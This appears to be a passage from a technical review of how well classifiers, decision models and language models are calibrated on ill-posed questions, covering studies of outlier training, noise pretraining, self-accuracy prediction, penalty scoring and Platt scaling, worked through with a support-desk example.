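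Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared the decision model Jev with 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, three of them pilots. They asked each language model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Jev was less accurate than the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, but its probabilities had a median calibration error of 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models. The stated confidence of the other three, all Claude models, was better calibrated than Jev's probabilities, and the best of them had a median error of 0.066.

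On one task, rating empathy in conversations between peer supporters, Jev's confidence barely predicted whether it was right. Its answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct 38.3% of the time, compared with a base rate of 37.1%. The 19 language models scored between 21 and 31 out of 100, averaged over the three classes, while random answers get 33. Yet a small classifier trained on labelled examples had scored 72 in an earlier study. The conversations evidently contain enough information to predict the labels, but the question may be close to unanswerable for a model that has only the instructions and has never seen how the annotators applied the labels.

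*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on a much wider range of tasks. Ten were decision models. For the 13 open language models, it used the probabilities they assigned to answer labels, and for the 7 closed ones, the probabilities they wrote out. On 78,362 questions that didn't involve acting as an agent, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 81.1% of the time, the decision model Decision-2.0-Vega-27B 73.0%, Jev 72.6% and GPT-6 Luna 71.2%. The best decision models had better-calibrated probabilities than the fast closed language models. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose to 75.6%, above Jev's, but its probabilities were less well calibrated.

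Decision models don't always match specialised methods. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) used Jev in place of the methods from 24 published papers. On 13 test sets where accuracies could be compared, Jev did worse than the original method on six. On three of those six, it usually matched the original method when it answered only the questions it was confident about, which were 41% to 87% of the total. On the other three, no confidence threshold achieved this.

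Jev's confidence is therefore informative on many ordinary questions. In the tests in *SanSi*, its mean confidence was 0.91 when it was right and 0.70 when it was wrong. On Munot's lists of wrong options, its mean was 0.58 to 0.83. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but Jev seems about as confident when every option is wrong as when it makes a mistake on an ordinary question.

### The evidence by kind of question

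The table brings together the main results for each kind of model. A dash means that none of the studies measured it.

| | Small trained classifier | Decision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual measure | Top probability | Top probability or rescaled confidence | Probability of an option's label, or stated confidence |
| Can it fall below chance? | No | No (rescaled confidence is 0 at chance) | Label probability: no, once rescaled to the options. Stated confidence: yes |
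| No correct option | Detects out-of-scope requests with AUROC 0.96–0.99 | Mean top probability 0.49–0.87 on lists of wrong options | GPT-4o mini's label probability fell by only 0.03 when "none of the above" replaced the answer |
| Missing information | – | Mean confidence 0.57–0.83 on documents without the evidence | In one example, a small Qwen model gave 0.98 where the target was 0.5 |
| False premise | – | Jev gave a medical answer to 52 of 100 questions about an invented organ (confidence not reported) | Confidence separates false premises from sound ones with AUROC 0.49–0.58 |
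| Meaningless or unfamiliar input | Mean top probability 0.83–0.92 in one digit network | – | Most models stated about 90–100% confidence without a usable mammogram |
| Equally good or disputed options | – | For a coin flip, Jev gave heads 0.80 and Bongard 0.50 | Reasoning models stated known odds to within half a point |

Readers can't rank the three kinds of model from the entries in a row, because the entries come from different questions and often use different measures. Even when Demir gave decision models and language models the same legal questions, only the decision models returned probabilities.

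The column for small classifiers has the fewest entries, partly because many ill-posed questions don't make sense for them. For example, a user can't ask a small classifier why a customer wants a refund unless it was trained to sort refund requests by reason.

Decision models also differ widely. *SanSi* reports that Jev gave a "hard" answer to 62.8% of the paper's unanswerable questions, while the SanSi model, which had trained on such questions, did so for 17.5%. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), removing a supporting sentence or passage lowered the probability of the answer it supported in 90% to 97% of cases, by 0.29 to 0.61 on average. The top probability may have fallen less, if another option gained what the supported answer lost.

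### Why the kinds are hard to compare

The differences between these models only partly match the division into three kinds. Laya is a decision model with 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters, about the size of a large trained classifier. Kev-9B is a 9-billion-parameter language model with extra training and a different output layer. OpenAI's decision service uses GPT-6 Luna, which is also available as an ordinary language model. In *System1-Arena*, the decision service was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 Luna (68.6% against 71.2%) but better calibrated. Since both use the same underlying model, much of the difference must come from how the answer is obtained from it.

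Comparisons within one kind of model have similar problems. In *SO-Arena*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed 18 decision models 597 questions twice, once with the correct option and once without it. Most models had to answer a separate question about whether the list contained a correct option. The AUROC of their answers ranged from little better than guessing to about 0.9. In families with two sizes, the larger model did better, but the larger models were based on Qwen3.8 and the smaller ones on the older Qwen3.5, so the improvement might have come from the newer base model instead of the size. Overall ability did not determine the results either, since Jev and two others did better on this test than the four decision models with the highest general scores.

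Training data makes an even larger difference. In Rafe and Das's test, DeBERTa-v3 had an AUROC of 0.62 without examples from CLINC150 and 0.99 after training on them. The trained version also had a fixed list of options built in, while the untrained version had to read them from the request, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the examples and how much from the fixed list. The decision model decider-2b, which was also trained on CLINC150 but reads its options from the request, had an AUROC of 0.89. The fixed list may explain part of the gap between decider-2b and the trained DeBERTa-v3, but the two models also differ in design, size and the rest of their training.

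Labelled examples also teach a model how common each class is. Brom traced the advantage of specially trained versions of Laya over Jev to this knowledge, partly by checking their default answer, the one they gave to an empty message. Other defaults don't reflect how common the classes are. The decision model in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* gave the same topic to 74% of its documents without evidence, although even the most common of the 12 topics was right for only 17%.

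How researchers measure confidence can matter as much as which model they test. For Qwen3.6-27B, the AUROC on out-of-scope requests was 0.65 with stated probabilities, 0.88 after reasoning and 0.93 with label probabilities. For Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities did slightly better than label probabilities. Researchers who tested only one method on one of these models could therefore conclude either that language models are much worse than decision models or that they are just as good.

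Jev's rescaled confidence and the entropy-based measure, which Laya returns according to Brom, can rank two answers differently by certainty. The probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 get a higher rescaled confidence than 0.58, 0.42 and 0 because their top probability is higher. But the entropy measure is 0.14 for the first set and 0.38 for the second, because the second rules out one option.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

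A better experiment would build every version from the same language model and change one thing at a time. Qwen3.5 would be a reasonable choice because it comes in several sizes and already underlies several decision models. The researchers could prepare five versions at each size:

| Version | Trained on examples of the task | Options | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | Yes | Built in | Top probability |
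| Specialised decision model | Yes | Read from the request | Top probability |
| General decision model | No, only on other tasks | Read from the request | Top probability |
| Language model, label | No | Read from the request | Probability of an option's label |
| Language model, stated | No | Read from the request | Written by the model |

Comparing the fixed classifier with the specialised decision model would show the effect of building the options into the model. The specialised and general decision models would differ only in whether they had trained on the task. Comparing the two language model versions would show the effect of the measurement method, and repeating every comparison at each model size would show the effect of size. A fixed classifier needs training examples, so the experiment could measure their effect only in models that read their options from the request.

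Each ill-posed question would need to be paired with a well-posed one that is as similar as possible. For the support desk, the researchers could pair the journalist's message with a real sales enquiry in similar words. To remove information, they could delete the sentence that shows which department should handle a message. They would need to balance the messages so that the four departments were equally likely after the deletion, making an even split the right answer. For false premises, they could train a classifier on the reasons given in refund requests and then show it messages from customers who want no refund. To give a fixed classifier two identical options, they could divide the billing examples at random between two classes.

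About 1,000 questions of each kind would be enough to estimate the share of answers at chance to within 3 percentage points. Rafe and Das's test had 200 out-of-scope requests, which would give a margin of about 7 points.

For every version, the researchers should report the shares of answers whose confidence is exactly at chance, close to chance (for example, below 0.1 after rescaling) and above a practical threshold such as 0.8. The AUROC between the ill-posed questions and their twins would show whether low confidence was specific to the ill-posed questions. Without it, a model that can't read its options, like Laya with 150 intents, would look excellent. A second AUROC, using only the twins the model got wrong, would show whether the model's confidence distinguishes ill-posed questions from difficult ones.

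The researchers should keep unrounded probabilities, count unreadable replies separately, and not force stated confidences to add up to 1. For the label method, they should also record how much probability the model gives to replies that aren't on the list. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* found almost none on ordinary questions, where the median share given to valid labels was 0.997 for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma. A rise on ill-posed questions would be a useful warning, but rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1 would hide it.

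Researchers could directly compare the confidence of Jev and other closed models by giving them the same questions. But TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size, design or training data, so outside researchers could not tell which of these caused any difference.

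## What lowers confidence on bad questions

Jev's training data might not explain its confidence on ill-posed questions, even if TypeSafe published the data, because ordinary training data don't show what to output when no option is correct. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If the correct label is billing, the loss is 0.05 when the model assigns billing 0.95 and 2.30 when it assigns billing 0.10. The journalist's message has no correct label among the four departments, so p is undefined and the loss can't be calculated.

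*Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) describes a family of open decision models trained this way. Training compares each answer with a label, or with a distribution of labels where the dataset has one. The smallest model has a calibration error of only 0.029 on Jothi's own benchmark of business documents, but that figure too covers only labelled questions. A developer who wants low confidence on the journalist's message must decide what the model should output instead.

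### An even split or an extra class

One possible target is an even split. The loss is then the average of −ln p over all K options:

L = −(1/K) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_K)

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product p₁ × … × p_K. Because the probabilities sum to 1, their product is largest when they are all equal, so the loss is lowest when each is 1/K. With four departments, the lowest loss is 1.39. An answer of 0.95 for sales and 0.017 for each of the others has a loss of 3.08. Each training step changes an option's score in proportion to the difference between its probability and 1/K, so training lowers the score for sales and raises the other three until all four are equal.

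The other common target is an extra class called "unknown". The loss for the journalist's message is then −ln p_unknown, which is lowest when "unknown" has a probability of 1. A model that learns this perfectly has a top probability of 1 on the message, and its confidence is justified. The software has to check which class has the top probability, because a confidence threshold alone would not reject the message.

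With the extra class, a high probability of "unknown" means that no department fits, whereas 0.25 for each of the four could also mean that all of them would do. But both targets are wrong for some ill-posed questions, such as those where billing and technical are equally good or where an incomplete patient record still makes one answer likely.

### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the even split to train small classifiers. They took a classifier that had already learned its classes and trained it a little longer on ordinary examples and on outliers, which belonged to none of the classes. They kept the usual loss for the ordinary examples and used the even-split loss for the outliers, weighted 0.5 for images and 1 for text. The outliers came from large general collections, such as pictures from the web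 or sentences from Wikipedia.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on other kinds of outliers. In the table, a false alarm is an ordinary input whose confidence falls below a threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers (90% for text).

| Classifier's task | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.89 | 0.98 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
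| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.73 | 0.88 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 0.83 | 0.98 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Types of question | 0.82 | 0.99 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.62 | 0.89 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, because the researchers had chosen the weight of the outlier loss to preserve it. They also tried adding a "reject" class. Training on outliers improved that version too, but it still detected outliers less well than the version trained to split its confidence evenly across classes. A third version scored each class separately and learned to give outliers a low score on all of them. It detected outliers almost as well as the even-split version, with an AUROC of 0.97 on CIFAR-10.

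The choice of training outliers matters a lot. Adding random noise to ordinary photographs didn't work, because the classifier soon memorised what the noise looked like and was no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Using more varied outliers helped up to a point. On one measure of detection, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5% after training on outliers from 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.

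The training outliers don't have to resemble the ones the classifier receives later. A classifier of house numbers got better at detecting emojis after training with pictures of natural scenes as outliers. For text, though, making the outliers more like the ordinary examples helped a lot. Otherwise the classifier can learn superficial differences between the two collections. If a support desk's email classifier trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it might have low confidence on encyclopedic prose but still send a journalist's email to sales. Misdirected emails from other companies would probably make better outliers.

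### Training on noise first

In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) use noise differently, training a network on it before any real data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026. They drew inspiration from the spontaneous activity in an animal's brain before birth, which shapes its neural connections before the senses provide any input.

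Cheon and Paik found that a network with random initial weights is often confident before it has learned anything. Their remedy is to train it on images of pure noise, each with a label drawn at random from the ten classes. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the network can't learn to predict them. Averaged over the ten equally likely labels, the cross-entropy for an image equals the even-split loss, so the network minimizes it by giving each class a probability of 0.10. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same target, but with a special loss.

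After the noise stage, the networks trained normally on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The main comparison used six-layer networks trained on 4,000 photographs. Without the noise stage, their average confidence was significantly higher than their accuracy. With the noise stage, Cheon and Paik found no significant difference between the two (ten networks, p = 0.43), and accuracy was also higher. The noise stage reduced calibration error at every network depth and dataset size they tried.

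The researchers then showed the trained networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Networks that had trained on noise first were significantly less confident, with confidence closer to the chance level of 0.10. Their confidence also distinguished house numbers from ordinary photographs significantly better. The preprint gives these results as graphs and significance tests without stating the averages, so it is hard to say how close confidence came to chance.

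These findings don't contradict the earlier study, where noise failed, because that study added noise to ordinary photographs and showed them to the network after it had learned its classes. The earlier failure is still a reason for caution, since nothing in the training on photographs that follows the noise keeps confidence low on unfamiliar photographs. The benefit was greatest for deep networks with little data, which are otherwise the most overconfident, and it may shrink as training continues. Cheon and Paik expect the method to work for language models too, but they tested only small image classifiers. A journalist's email also resembles an ordinary support message much more than a house number resembles a photograph of a frog.

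### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A language model can also learn to estimate the probability that its own answer is right. These estimates don't have to add up to 1 across the options, so when no option is correct, the target for each is 0, which is below the chance level of 1/K for K options.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open language models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and every question had a correct option. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to that option. They tested the models on topics left out of the training, such as ophthalmology for the medical questions.

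Before training, the confidence that the models stated was practically unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the trained models gave their estimate through an added output and not in words.)

Yax and colleagues then computed each model's consistency as well as its accuracy, to see what the trained estimates followed. Consistency is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it splits the probability evenly. Several open decision models use the same entropy-based formula for confidence. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

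On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its chance of answering correctly had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates were far too high on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the chance level. On arithmetic, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test questions were very similar to the training questions. On medicine and science questions, the arithmetic-trained models' estimates again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

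An estimate that follows consistency will be too high for an ill-posed question that always gets the same answer. If a model gives sales 0.95 for the journalist's message and divides the rest evenly, its consistency is 0.82, so the estimate would be about 0.8 even though the chance of being right is 0. The estimate would be low only for messages on which the model's choice varied between departments, and the option probabilities for those messages would have been low anyway.

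Asking the same question several times can also miss errors, because a model may repeat its mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared answers to 100 trivia questions with three further answers from the same model. All three further answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight.

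Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because its confidence can be as high for a false belief as for a true one. That is plausible for a mistaken fact about ophthalmology, but it applies less to the journalist, because the message itself shows that no department fits. Training on similar messages with a target of 0 might help a model detect this, but the experiment included no such questions. Its results on unfamiliar topics suggest that this ability might not carry over to ill-posed questions very different from those in training.

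### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to how developers test models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so a model optimised for such tests should always guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth may give some.

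When a question has no correct option, a guess and "I don't know" both score 0. But a model can rarely rule out every option. If it assigns a 4% chance that some department fits the journalist's message, and a 95% chance that, if one does, it is sales, then guessing sales has an expected score of 0.04 × 0.95, or 0.038, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

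p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 0.67). An answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6, and one with a 25% chance has −2. The guess of sales, at 0.038, now has an expected score of −2.85, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

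This works only if the model's estimate of p is already low. A model that wrongly gives sales a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.8, so it answers. Stating the penalty in the prompt changes how confident a model has to be before it answers, but not how confident it is. Training with the penalty could change the model's confidence if the training included questions without a correct option, since every confident answer to those would lose 3 points.

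Some evidence suggests that models already act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o became more likely to abstain as its probability for its answer fell, even without being given a threshold. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a calibrated probability of 77%. By that standard, it would usually answer an ill-posed question that left it 90% confident.

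*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests the proposal on open models. Some of its prompts state the threshold. Others give only the penalty, so the model has to infer that losing 4 points for an error implies a threshold of 0.8. One version deducts nothing for errors and awards 0.75 points for "I don't know", which implies the same threshold as a penalty of 3. A model that declines a third of the questions whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.8 has become more cautious, but it isn't following the threshold.

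### Asking whether the question can be answered

Software can screen out bad questions without relying on low confidence, by first asking the model whether a question has an answer and posing it only if the model says yes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are too confident in answers that appear in the conversation as their own, and asking first avoids this problem because the model hasn't answered yet.

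Asking models beforehand whether they can answer correctly seems to help little without training. Yax and colleagues also asked beforehand, and before training the replies were nearly worthless, even on sound questions. Wagner's results for false premises come closest to comparing asking before with asking after. Asking models whether they could answer correctly worked only slightly better than asking whether their answer was true.

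Training helps more. The model that Ahn and colleagues trained to decide first whether to check a question or answer it caught most of the faulty questions, although it may have done so partly by recognizing the style in which students wrote them. The wording of the preliminary question probably matters as well. "Does any of these departments deal with this message?" is about the defect itself, whereas "Can you answer this?" is about the model's ability, and a model that has no difficulty choosing the sales department could reasonably say yes.

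### Good questions declined

Any method can catch more ill-posed questions by declining more questions of every kind. To control for this, *I-CALM* (2026), which tells models the payoffs for answering and abstaining, compares its method with an ordinary probability threshold set so that the model answers the same share of questions.

The balance also depends on how rare ill-posed questions are. Suppose again that 37 of every 1,000 messages to the support desk fit no department, which leaves 963 good ones. The table applies rates from published experiments to these messages.

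| Method and original task | Ill-posed messages caught (of 37) | Good messages declined (of 963) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, newsgroup posts | 33 | 408 |
| Threshold after training on outliers, newsgroup posts | 33 | 47 |
| Threshold, film reviews | 33 | 721 |
| Threshold after training on outliers, film reviews | 33 | 263 |
| Asking Jev whether a summary is correct | 26 | 77 |
| "Out of scope" option for Jev, assistant requests | 22 | 3 |

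The rows come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the methods, though they show how quickly false alarms add up. Asking Jev about the defect leads to only 8% of good items being declined, but good messages are so common that they would make up about three in four of those declined. Training on outliers is well worth doing for newsgroup posts, where staff would read about 360 fewer good messages per 1,000. The reduction is even larger for film reviews, but the desk would still decline more than a quarter of its good messages.

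Stating a penalty for wrong answers also makes a model withhold correct ones. With a threshold of 0.75, a calibrated model declines every question it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, so on those questions it withholds about seven correct answers for every three errors it avoids. That is the right policy if an error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If errors do less harm than that, the model withholds more correct answers than it needs to.

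The noise stage, by contrast, made the networks more accurate. It also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, so some of them may still fall below a fixed threshold. Lower confidence is an improvement in an overconfident network, but a desk would have to choose its threshold again.

### Recalibration on local data

A user who can't retrain a model can still adjust its probabilities. Molas, who argues that one general model can't be calibrated for every user's data, recommends a method called Platt scaling. The user collects a few hundred answers from real use, marks each one right or wrong, and fits a curve that turns the model's score s into a new probability:

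P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The fitting chooses a and b so that the new probabilities match the marks as well as possible.

Some ill-posed questions can be used in Platt scaling even though they have no single correct label, because the method only needs to know whether the classifier's answer was right or wrong. Nobody can name the right department for the journalist's message, but anyone can see that "sales" was wrong. Where billing and technical would both do, the user can count either as right. This works less well when reviewers disagree or the decisive fact never comes to light. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, notes a related problem with the most common recalibration method, which divides all the scores by one number. Its justification assumes that every item has a single fixed label, while real labels often reflect a range of opinions. Users may also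 throw out the awkward cases before they start, as Snowflake did with complaints that matched none of its categories.

Even with the right marks, recalibration does little for the journalist. Suppose the desk accepts 837 messages, all at 0.95, of which 760 are right and 37 fit no department. Recalibration would lower all 837 scores to 0.91, which is correct on average, but at a threshold of 0.8 the desk would still accept every message. As long as a is positive, the curve never changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC between good and ill-posed messages stays the same.

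Changing the temperature doesn't help here either. In the softmax example, the payout message and the journalist's message both got 0.95 because the leading department was 4 points ahead in each. At a temperature of 2, both get 0.71, and any other temperature would also give them equal confidence.

One curve may not suit even all the well-posed questions. Molas cites a case in which Jev gave heads a probability of 0.92 for a fair coin. A curve that turned 0.92 into 0.5 would correct that answer but make the probability wrong for every support message on which 0.92 was about right. Separate curves for different kinds of question would help, and Jothi partly does this by fitting a separate temperature for each of the yes/no, Choice and Score question types. But a user would need to know which questions were ill-posed before giving them their own curve.

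The curve might work better with a second input, such as the model's answer to a separate question about whether any department fits. Two messages with the same 0.95 for sales could then get different probabilities. But it is hard to find enough examples to fit the curve. If 3.7% of messages belong to no department, a sample of 300 contains about 11 of them, and collecting 100 would require reading and marking about 2,700 messages.
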